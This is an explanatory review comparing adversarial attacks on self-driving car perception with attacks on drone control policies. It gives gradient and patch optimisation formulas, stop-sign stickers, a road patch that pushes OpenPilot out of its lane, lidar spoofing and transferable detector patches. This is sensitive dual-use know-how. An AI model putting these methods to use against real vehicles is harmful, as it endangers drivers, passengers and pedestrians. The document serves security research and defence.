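# Adversarial attacks on self-driving car perception and on drone control policies: a comparison

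## What is attacked in a self-driving car, and what in a drone?

Self-driving cars and autonomous drones depend on neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that engineers set by training on examples. In a car, these networks mostly do perception, which means turning sensor data into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "stop sign, 20 m ahead". In a drone (here, a small aircraft with several rotors), a network's output sometimes goes almost directly to the flight controls. Both kinds of network can fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make the network give a wrong output. Researchers have built such attacks for both vehicles, but usually against different parts.

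A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates adversarial examples from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a network during training. An attacker using an adversarial example changes only the input to a trained network, leaving its parameters unchanged.

### Adversarial examples and patches

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss when a network with parameters $\theta$ receives the image $x$ and the right answer is $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts $x$ to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem as

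$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The most common choice limits every pixel separately: none may move by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, which mathematicians write as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference.

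The usual way to solve the problem is to follow the gradient, that is, to compute for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

so every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction does harm. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and after each one it pulls the image back inside the allowed set.

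Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, show this for a linear function $g(x) = w \cdot x$. The most damaging change that alters each input by at most $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon \operatorname{sgn}(w)$, which shifts the output by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. No term in this sum is negative, so the effects never cancel. For an image of 160 by 96 pixels, the input size of one drone network described below, the sum has 15,360 terms. Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions, which is why the one-step method works on them at all.

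To test whether gradient methods find the worst possible change to an image, Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. The evidence came from two datasets of small images, so it supports using the method as a stress test but doesn't prove that the result holds for a vehicle's camera.

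The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and maximises the probability that the network gives it. If the network outputs a position, the attacker instead minimises the distance between that output and a chosen position. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flying Adversarial Patches* that an untargeted attack gives the attacker no control over the outcome and might even make the network perform better.

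To change every pixel of an image, an attacker normally needs access to it between the camera and the network. Anyone with that much access to a vehicle's software has simpler options. For example, in *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) study an attacker who overwrites a drone's commands in memory after the network has produced them, which requires no adversarial example.

An adversarial patch gets in through the lens instead. It is a printed pattern that causes the error when a camera sees it, with no access to the victim's data or software. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see and confined it to part of the picture. Within that part they replaced the image outright. Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ stand for the image $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change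 of size. The patch they looked for was

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many images, placements and transformations, and it does most of the work. An ordinary adversarial example fits one image. A patch that scores well on this average has to succeed against backgrounds the attacker has never seen. In one demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence; with a printed sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99%. A plain picture of a toaster, which the team tested as a control, did much worse than the computed patch.

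An attacker can use a patch without access to the victim, but needs knowledge of some network to compute it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim network's parameters and can calculate the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters, and NIST lists two ways around this. The attacker can send the network many inputs and learn from its outputs, or build the attack on a substitute network and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one network to work on another.

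Attacks built on one model can also fool another, but they are weaker than white-box attacks, which are built with full knowledge of the target. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. It classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transferred ones. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a phone app they had not designed it for, and it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. To fill that much of a vehicle's camera image, an object would have to be bigger or much closer to the camera.

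### The software of a self-driving car

Researchers know most about attacks on self-driving cars with a modular design, in which each program passes its results to the next. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving software, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the main parts of this design as perception, localisation, prediction and planning.

Suppose a pedestrian steps towards the kerb. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Some detection networks put a box and a label on the pedestrian, while others find the lanes and traffic lights. A tracker links boxes from one frame to the next, so that the car keeps track of the pedestrian when detection fails for a moment. Localisation estimates the car's position. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will soon be and how fast they will be moving. Planning then picks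 a trajectory, perhaps one that stops before the crossing, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Control often uses a PID controller, a formula that corrects in proportion to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

An error early in this chain may not affect how the car drives. Shen and colleagues distinguish component-level success, where an attack changes one network's output, from system-level success, where it changes what the whole car does. A network may miss an object that is still too far away to require braking, or the tracker may keep following an object that the network briefly misses. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that later stages can instead amplify an error as they combine sensor data and compute trajectories. The two accounts are compatible, because an error's effect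 depends on the stages between the attacked network and the wheels, and a modular car has several.

Some cars instead use an end-to-end design, in which one network maps sensor data to a planned path or straight to driving commands. Such designs are no longer limited to demonstrations, which were their only use according to Shen and colleagues, whose search of the main conferences stopped at 2021. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, whose review runs to May 2025, report an industry trend towards end-to-end designs and a wider move to systems that depend mainly on cameras, with Tesla as their leading example.

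Even an end-to-end car usually keeps some conventional code after the network. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, catalogued nine open-source driving agents from a competition in CARLA, a driving simulator. Six predict waypoints, which are points along the intended path, and a PID controller converts these into steering and throttle. Some also have a rule that discards the network's direction when it points too far from the next GPS target on the route.

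### The two loops of a follow-me drone

A drone that follows and films its owner has a shorter chain. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two nested loops. The inner loop runs in the flight controller. It keeps the aircraft stable and adjusts the motors to reach a setpoint, which is a target position, heading or speed. The outer loop produces the setpoints from camera images.

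The outer loop starts with a tracking network. It takes an initial picture of the person and the current camera frame, and outputs a set of candidate boxes, each with a centre, a width, a height and a confidence score. The system keeps the box with the highest score and uses a simple rule to steer the drone. When the box drifts away from the centre of the frame, the drone turns, shifts sideways or changes height until the person is central again. When the box shrinks or grows, the drone moves forward or backs away until the box regains its original size. The rule uses box size to judge distance because a person twice as far away looks half as tall.

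Very little processing follows the network in the drone compared with the modular car. The rule uses only four numbers, so a false box of plausible shape leads to a false setpoint. The inner loop offers no protection, because it holds the aircraft steady while carrying out whatever setpoint it receives. The resulting movement also changes the next camera image, forming a closed loop in which one error can lead to another.

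### Two meanings of "control policy"

The literature on drones uses "control policy" in two senses. In the strict sense, it means a learned map from observation to action. Salehi and Pattabiraman write this for a drone as $a_t = \pi(s_t, g_t)$. At time $t$, the policy $\pi$ takes the drone's estimated state $s_t$, such as its position and velocity, and the next waypoint $g_t$. It returns the action $a_t$, which consists of pitch, roll, thrust and a factor that scales the overall speed.

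The observation can also be an image or something derived from one. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a real racing drone whose policy converts masks (simplified images that mark the course gates) directly into motor commands. A review of learned flight, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), treats this as the alternative to the usual sequence of perception, planning and control. Such a policy produces no intermediate output like "person, 3 m ahead" for other software to check.

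In the looser sense, an attack on a drone's control can target a perception network whose output becomes a setpoint almost unchanged. The main case is PULP-Frontnet, a publicly available network for a very small drone. From each image it estimates four numbers: the distance to a person, the person's horizontal and vertical offset, and the direction the person is facing. The flight software then computes the setpoint that keeps the person in the middle of the view. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* that manipulating this output directly influences the drone's motion. Yet PULP-Frontnet, like a car's pedestrian detector, only describes the scene and does not choose an action. It differs from the detector because its output goes through very little further processing before it affects the vehicle's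 motion.

A network on board a drone may not affect its flight. In their earlier study, Hanfeld and colleagues contrast attacks on two networks. One network inspects bridges for damage, and a wrong answer from it doesn't change the flight path. The other, DroNet, outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision, so an attack on it could change how the drone flies.

Most patch attacks on drones, including those on follow-me drones, target perception networks whose output determines a setpoint. Attacks on control policies in the strict sense also exist, mostly in simulation. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) used false satellite positions to cut a simulated drone's mission success from about 98% to 28–29%.

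### Two differences at once

Comparing car attacks with drone attacks therefore means varying both the vehicle and the part under attack. More than 86% of the car studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed target perception, and at most 6.2% target end-to-end driving. The relevant drone attacks are the ones that move the aircraft. If drones turn out to be easier to misdirect, the reason may be that they move in three dimensions and cannot pull over. It may also be the short path from network to motors, which a car can have too. Comparing a car's sign classifier with a drone's learned controller is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

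The table below sorts attacks by vehicle and by the attacked network's output. Later sections use it to judge which differences come from flight and which from control.

| | Perception: the network describes the world | Control policy: the network chooses a path or movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Car** | Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, which make a classifier misread road signs; NIST describes the attack | Wong and colleagues: patches against complete driving agents in a simulator |
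| **Drone** | Xie and colleagues: a patterned umbrella that draws follow-me drones closer | Panda: false satellite positions against a learned navigation policy in a simulator |

Each row of the table is a vehicle, and each column is a type of network. The columns are only roughly comparable, because both perception examples use real objects, while both policy examples come from simulation, and Panda's attack does not involve a camera. Other candidates for the right-hand column would make the two only slightly more comparable. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches against newer end-to-end driving planners, and *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) applies projected gradient descent to a drone's navigation policy, again in simulation.

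The attack on PULP-Frontnet targets a drone's perception, so it belongs in the lower left cell, although its effect on the drone resembles that of an attack on a policy. Its closest counterpart among cars is an attack on perception. The two attacks differ in the vehicle and in the number of stages between the network and the motors.

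## Why has most of the research been about cars?

The claim that research on adversarial attacks has concentrated on cars comes mainly from researchers who study attacks on drones. In October 2022, Hanfeld, Hönig and colleagues presented a plan for one drone to steer another with printed patches in *Adversarial Attacks On Aerial Vehicle Policies*. They wrote on their poster that state-of-the-art attacks focused mainly on autonomous vehicles and not on drone policies. A year later, in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld and colleagues wrote more cautiously that "many" attacks focus on autonomous driving, and discussed only three earlier attacks relevant to drones. In 2025, Xie and colleagues wrote that research on the security of AI in autonomous systems had primarily targeted self-driving vehicles, and named a study of collision avoidance with stereo cameras as one of the first to look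 at drones.

Each of these groups was introducing its own drone attack, and a new attack looks more original if few came before it. Their claim is plausible, but confirming it would require a count of the published papers.

### What the literature counts show

None of the large reviews counts adversarial attacks separately for cars and drones, so the evidence that most of the research is about cars is indirect. Shen and colleagues collected 53 papers on driving AI, which account for 63 entries in their tables, 54 for attacks and 9 for defences. The earliest dates from 2017, and 85% appeared after 2019. These numbers show that the car literature is large and recent. Because the review covers only driving, they don't measure how small the drone literature is.

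Lopez Pellicer and colleagues searched more broadly, using terms such as "autonomous systems" and "robotics". Of the 237 papers in their final set, 158 concern computer vision in general and 79 concern autonomous systems. They don't divide those 79 by vehicle, but the six earlier surveys of attacks on autonomous systems that they discuss are all about road vehicles. These six surveys are a small sample that the reviewers chose themselves, but they are consistent with what the drone researchers say.

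*SoK: The Cyber Attack Surface of Unmanned Vehicles* (Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, 2026), a still larger review, seems to point the other way. It gathered 1,899 studies of attacks on unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, and the vast majority of the titles it collected concern drones. It lists 14 representative surveys on aerial vehicles and three on ground vehicles, one of which is about crossing rough terrain.

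The reviewers' search required a word such as "drone", "UAV" or "unmanned vehicle" in the title and included no term for self-driving cars. They also excluded studies of general automotive security unless the vehicle was unmanned. A paper about fooling a car's sign detector would rarely have entered the collection, so the 1,899 studies cannot show whether research on adversarial attacks has focused more on cars or drones. They do rule out one explanation for the gap, that security researchers have ignored drones.

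### What drone security research is about

Most of this research concerns radio. Jamming overwhelms a radio link with interference, so the drone loses contact with its operator or stops receiving satellite signals. Spoofing sends fake signals, for example to make a satellite receiver compute a false position. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe jamming as the universal way to deny service and satellite spoofing as the dominant way to corrupt navigation.

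Their search may exaggerate this pattern, because they supplemented the main query with three others on communication protocols, radio links and satellite navigation, but ran none on neural networks. However, *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025), a separate survey, shows much the same pattern. It tabulates 21 earlier surveys published between 2015 and 2024. About half name communication or networks in their stated focus. Others cover forensics, path planning or the construction industry, and none lists adversarial examples as its subject.

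Part of the field treats the drone as the danger. *SoK - Security and Privacy in the Age of Drones* (2019) reviews ways to detect and disable drones that spy on people or fly where they are not allowed. It includes a forecast that the market for these countermeasures would reach $1.85 billion by 2024. Researchers working on that problem want to find a drone or bring it down, so they usually have no reason to study how its neural network processes images.

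Shen and colleagues compared the driving-AI literature with drone security as an earlier review had described it:

| | Driving AI | Drone security |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that go through software or data links | 11.1% | 53.8% |
| Works that test the effect on the whole vehicle | 25.4% | 100% of attacks |
| Share of works on attacks | 85.7% | 51% |
| Share of works on defences | 14.3% | 49% |

The drone percentages rest on few studies; Shen and colleagues count only 19 drone attacks when they compare attackers' goals. The kind of attack probably accounts for part of the difference in the second row, so that row may overstate how much more thorough drone researchers are. A researcher who jams a radio link has to watch the drone to learn whether the attack worked, while one who fools a sign detector can stop after reading the detector's output.

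### Drones with no network to fool

The best explanation for the gap is that many drones had no neural network controlling their flight. Rout and Kumar define a drone as an aircraft that operates remotely under human supervision. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), most small drones navigate by GPS alone when they follow waypoints, stay inside a permitted area or return home.

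A drone like this may well carry a camera, but the pictures are for the pilot or the customer, so a printed pattern won't make it turn. An attacker who wants to move the drone targets its GPS signal instead, because a false position will change its course and, as Sharifi and colleagues point out, civilian GPS signals are unencrypted.

By contrast, Shen and colleagues observe that designers of driving software mostly try to achieve autonomy with onboard sensing alone. An outsider who wants to influence such a car has to work through its sensors, and the camera is the obvious one to try. Of the studies of attacks on perception and defences for it, 60% concern cameras and another 21.5% concern lidar.

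The sources document both designs, but it is an inference that these designs led researchers to different attacks. The inference is strong because it explains both the large literature on drone radio and the small literature on drone vision. It fits research drones less well, since DroNet and PULP-Frontnet, the two vision networks described earlier, were available for anyone to attack, but only a few people did.

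### Public signs and public data

Road signs and lane markings are easy to attack because everyone can see them, their designs are standardized, and they stay in place. An attacker can photograph a stop sign, compute an adversarial pattern for it and print the result without access to the car that will drive past.

Researchers have made heavy use of such surfaces. Half of the attacks that Shen and colleagues collected change an object's appearance, with stickers, posters or camouflage on stop signs, road surfaces, other vehicles and billboards. They suggest that this approach is popular because it applies the pixel changes of ordinary adversarial examples directly in the physical world. The convenience of signs may also have drawn researchers to cars in the first place, but this is an inference.

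There is no equivalent surface in the sky. Earlier attacks on tracking networks had used sheets of printed paper. Xie and colleagues judged these barely visible from the air, so they put their pattern on an umbrella.

Road signs cannot fully explain the focus on cars, because 27.8% of the driving attacks interfere with a sensor directly, for example by firing laser pulses at a lidar.

Public data probably mattered as well. An attack on a sign detector needs photographs and a trained network. Shen and colleagues found that 74.6% of studies measured only the output of the component under attack. Among studies of camera-based object detection, the most heavily studied part of the car, only 7.4% tested the effect on driving. Driving simulators such as CARLA help researchers test a whole car, which most studies did not do, so the availability of simulators can explain only part of the focus on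 cars.

The few early drone attacks support the point about data. One of the three that Hanfeld and colleagues discuss used DroNet, and their own attack used PULP-Frontnet and 4,028 test images from its developers. The title of the paper that introduced DroNet, "Learning to fly by driving", indicates that even this drone network drew on work with cars. Both attacks used networks that were already published, though two cases are limited evidence.

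Another possible reason is the number of cars on the road and the harm they can do. Shen and colleagues give this as a reason for their own review, noting that cars are heavy and fast, that they share public space with other people, and that millions of Teslas have the Autopilot driver-assistance system. It is unclear how much this motivated other researchers.

### An early template

The first paper in the driving collection, from 2017, argued that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples for object detection in autonomous vehicles. In 2018 two groups answered with physical attacks that worked against camera-based detectors. The number of papers then grew quickly, and hiding stop signs from a detector became the most popular attack on driving AI.

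Drone researchers still borrow from this work. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) discusses the danger to drones mostly by citing general papers on adversarial examples and the road-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues, with only a couple of references specific to drones. Panda, who looks for situations where a drone's learned navigation fails, cites DeepTest, KING and AdvSim, three methods for testing self-driving cars in difficult conditions.

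These citations show that researchers borrowed the template, but not that it kept them working on cars. It could have had the opposite effect, because a ready-made method also makes it easier to start studying drones.

The networks covered in the traffic-monitoring review find vehicles in pictures taken from above and do not steer the drone. Including attacks on them in a count of drone papers would make the literature on misdirecting drones look larger than it is.

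### The cost of testing

The evidence that danger and regulation kept researchers away from drones is weak. Test flights can end in crashes, and the law restricts where drones may fly. Rout and Kumar mention limits near airports and critical infrastructure. But no source here reports a study that regulation prevented, and every drone attack in the comparison above included a test on the whole vehicle.

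Cars are harder to test than drones. According to Shen and colleagues, a real self-driving car for research costs about $250,000, and researchers also need a test site, a lot of engineering time and a way to stay safe while they try to make the car fail. Hanfeld and colleagues needed only two small drones for the physical tests in their second 2023 study.

Researchers have studied attacks on cars more than attacks on drones, even though a full test costs more with a car. They mostly avoided that cost by testing the perception network without the car.

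### Drones that steer by camera

The main reason for the gap is weakening, because people can now buy drones that use a neural network to follow a person. Xie and colleagues report that US police departments already use such drones to track individuals and that consumer models typically follow a person from within 20 metres. They demonstrated their umbrella attack on three commercial models in 2025.

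Some of the people doing this work came from car security. Ningfei Wang, Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both the 2022 review of driving AI and the umbrella study. The overlap is a sign of the shift, but it also means the best count of car attacks and the 2025 claim that cars dominate the research come partly from the same people.

Surveys of drone security have begun to cover adversarial attacks. Sharifi and colleagues list perception as one of four areas that attackers can exploit, along with communication, navigation and software. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh include adversarial machine learning among the nine representative attacks in their review, and discuss it mainly as a threat to groups of drones that share what their sensors detect.

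*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) examines trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network and later triggers. The attack requires a drone that relies on such a network to land. *Manipulated Road Signs*, from heise online, reports on a study in which prepared signs misled the AI systems of both cars and drones.

Work on cars continues, with new reviews such as *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), which covers attacks on perception and sensor fusion. Without yearly counts of papers on each type of vehicle, it is impossible to tell whether drone research is growing fast enough to catch up.

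## How is a car's perception attacked, and does the car then misbehave?

To change how a car drives, an adversarial pattern must still fool the perception network after it has been printed and filmed by a moving camera in changing light. The network's error must then carry through tracking, planning and control. Researchers made quick progress on printed patterns, but evidence about the car's behaviour came later and is much less favourable to the attacker.

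### Making a pattern that survives the camera

An adversarial example computed for a single image file is fragile. A slight change of angle or lighting is often enough to restore the right answer. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building such disturbances into the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for

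$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered one and $\hat{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn at random from a range $T$. The function $d$ measures how different two pictures look. The method searches for a change that works on average across these transformations and that also, on average, looks small to the camera. The patch formula of Brown and colleagues averages in the same way but does not limit the size of the change.

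The method cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step it estimates it from a random sample of transformations. It calculates how changes to the pattern would affect the network's output under each transformation, then adjusts the pattern accordingly. For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel in the rendered image is roughly a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, so the method can calculate the gradient with respect to that pattern.

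Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball and photographed each 100 times from many angles. An image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and gave another wrong answer in 16%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and gave another wrong answer in 31%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

An attack that must work under a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. A car sees a road sign from far away and then from close up, at a shifting angle and in any weather, so a pattern that works throughout the approach will usually be visible to people. Attackers therefore disguise the pattern as graffiti or dirt rather than try to make it invisible.

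Printing causes a further problem, since a printer cannot produce every colour that a computer can calculate. Athalye and colleagues treated colour errors as one more random transformation. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, instead added a penalty, the non-printability score, which they took from earlier work on face recognition:

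$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the product multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. Minimising the sum therefore pushes the pattern towards colours the printer can reproduce accurately.

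### Stickers on a stop sign

The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs, which they presented at a conference in 2018, became the best-known attack on driving AI. Their calculation combined three aims:

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)), \hat{y}\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ limits the change $\delta$ to chosen areas of the sign, because an attacker can put stickers on a sign but cannot alter the trees behind it. The first term keeps the change small, and the second keeps it printable. The third measures how far the network's output is from the wrong output the attacker wants, averaged over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign. $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each picture.

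Athalye and colleagues averaged over simulated transformations. Eykholt and colleagues also included photographs of real signs, taken from various distances and angles and in different light, because simulations may miss physical effects that nobody thought to model.

In the lab, black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions. In video filmed from a car approaching the sign at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second classifier, the stickers worked from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

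This test used a smartphone camera carried by the car and none of the car's own software. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves and cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used partly random crops instead, the stickers produced the intended wrong label in 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other.

Cropping matters because nobody crops the camera image for a car. The car needs a detector, a network that finds the sign in the whole frame and names it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the sticker attacks did not fool detectors, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which moves the pattern from the sign to the camera, still cited that result. The objection was correct about the original stickers, but by 2019 physical attacks had fooled detectors too, including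 an improved version of Eykholt and colleagues' method.

### A patch on the road

Lane centring steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver watches. A network finds the lane lines in the camera image, and a controller computes a path between them and the steering needed to follow it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked this function with a printed road patch that looks like a dirty repair. They left the real lane lines visible so that a driver would see nothing wrong with the lane.

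Fooling the network in one frame barely moves the car, because the software studied limits changes in steering angle to 0.25° every hundredth of a second. The angle can change by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives, which at 45 mph moves the car no more than 0.3 mm sideways. A typical car must drift 0.735 m to leave its lane on a US highway, and 0.285 m on a local road.

The car drifts faster the longer the error persists. If the steering angle grows steadily, the car's heading changes roughly with the square of the elapsed time and its sideways position with the cube. A patch that misleads the network in every frame for about a second can therefore take the car out of its lane.

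It is hard to compute in advance whether an attack will keep working from frame to frame, because the attack changes the later camera images. If the network places the lane too far to the right, the car steers right and the next frame shows more of the road on that side. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict where it would be after each steering command, then warped recorded images to show the road from that position.

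They also needed a new measure of success, since a lane network outputs curves and not labels. They optimised the bend in the detected lane rather than the steering angle, because gradients could not pass through the controller that calculates the angle.

The team tested the patch on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real drives. The patch pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of them, in 0.903 seconds or less on average. An average driver takes about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver would usually react too late. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

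Sato and colleagues also fed a recorded trace of the attack into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials although its automatic emergency braking was on. The trials show that a real car follows the faulty steering, but they did not test whether a printed patch on a real road would produce that steering.

This remains one of the strongest cases of an attack that changes how a car moves, but two conditions favoured the attacker. Sato and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the victim's software, which an attacker could gain by buying the same system. Lane centring also has only one network and one controller between the camera and the steering.

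### A vehicle made of laser pulses

The later stages of a longer processing chain can help or hinder an attacker, as an attack on lidar shows. The attacker can make the sensor record points in empty space by sending laser pulses that resemble reflections of the lidar's own pulses. The detection network may then report a vehicle there.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such a false vehicle can cause unnecessary braking. In the direct way, the false vehicle appears just in front of the car and the planner brakes at once. Creating a false vehicle less than 5 m away is difficult on newer sensors, because an attacker can add only a limited number of points within a narrow angle.

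The indirect route starts with a false moving vehicle at medium distance. If the attacker sustains it over several frames, the tracker follows it like any other vehicle. The prediction module then extends its path across the car's own, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision predicted in the near future. The attacker therefore does not need to place anything close to the car. On both routes, the false points must also outweigh the data from the car's other sensors.

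Zhang and colleagues built these chains by hand from published work. Two experts analysed each attack separately and then reconciled their versions. The chains show plausible routes to braking, but not how often an attack would succeed.

### Patches that transfer between detectors

Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed in 2022 assume full knowledge of the victim's system, and only 9.3% assume none. Manufacturers rarely publish their networks, so an outsider often has to develop an attack on a different network and rely on it transferring to the car's.

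Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, try to improve transfer to other detectors by computing one patch against both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The idea is that a pattern that fools two dissimilar networks is more likely to exploit a weakness that others share. The method adjusts how much each detector counts during the calculation so that neither dominates. It also blanks out random parts of the patch, which spreads the effect over the whole surface.

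They measured the damage with mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. SSD was the only detector in the main comparison that had not been used to compute the patch. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD scored 52.1 with a plain white patch, 37.5 with the best earlier adversarial patch and 32.1 with the new one. On another collection the difference between the two adversarial patches was smaller, 28.8 with the earlier one and 26.3 with the new one.

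The patch clearly transfers, but success on one unseen detector is weak evidence that it would transfer widely. The choice of networks used to compute a patch also seems to matter in ways that are hard to predict. YOLOv5 scored 33.1 against a patch computed on YOLOv5 and SSD, but only 28.2 against one computed without it, on Faster R-CNN and SSD.

Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches in real scenes and placed simulated ones on trucks in CARLA. In both settings they ran a detector on the images and examined its output, so they did not measure a car's behaviour.

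### How often researchers test the whole car

This is the usual practice in the field. Of the 63 entries in Shen and colleagues' tables, 90.5% tested the attacked component and 25.4% tested the whole system, with ten entries doing both. A system-level test here means running the full driving software in a closed loop, with a real vehicle or in simulation.

Shen and colleagues built a testing platform and attacked stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting to compare the effects on the detector and on the car. The two sets of results often contradicted each other under common driving conditions.

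*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks could make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without changing the behaviour of a complete driving system. The paper's own experiments used small model cars with a very short processing chain, in which a network picks a point on the road ahead and a simple controller steers towards it. Projecting false lane lines onto the track made the cars' steering deviate strongly. This contrast supports the idea that the software after the network determines much of an attack's effect on driving, although model cars moving at 1–2 metres per second are weak evidence about cars in traffic.

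### Testing the cars that people buy

Researchers can also test a finished product by observing only its behavior. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues generated altered speed-limit signs using their own classifiers, screened about 1,500 candidates against another network, and printed a small selection. They then drove an unnamed production car past the signs on a test track in the Negev desert, at 30–70 km/h and at different times of day, and recorded what the car's sign recognition reported.

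About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The count includes signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute. It excludes signs that the car ignored; Morgulis and colleagues considered it reasonable for the car to ignore a strange sign.

Results from one car are weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not identify the four, which come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They estimate that the brands that make these cars accounted for about a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

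Wang and colleagues studied hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from recognising a real sign. Three earlier methods had already done this in the physical world on networks other than the one used to compute them. One was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers for detectors, and the others came from Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the methods with advice from the original researchers. In repeats of the original tests, the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better.

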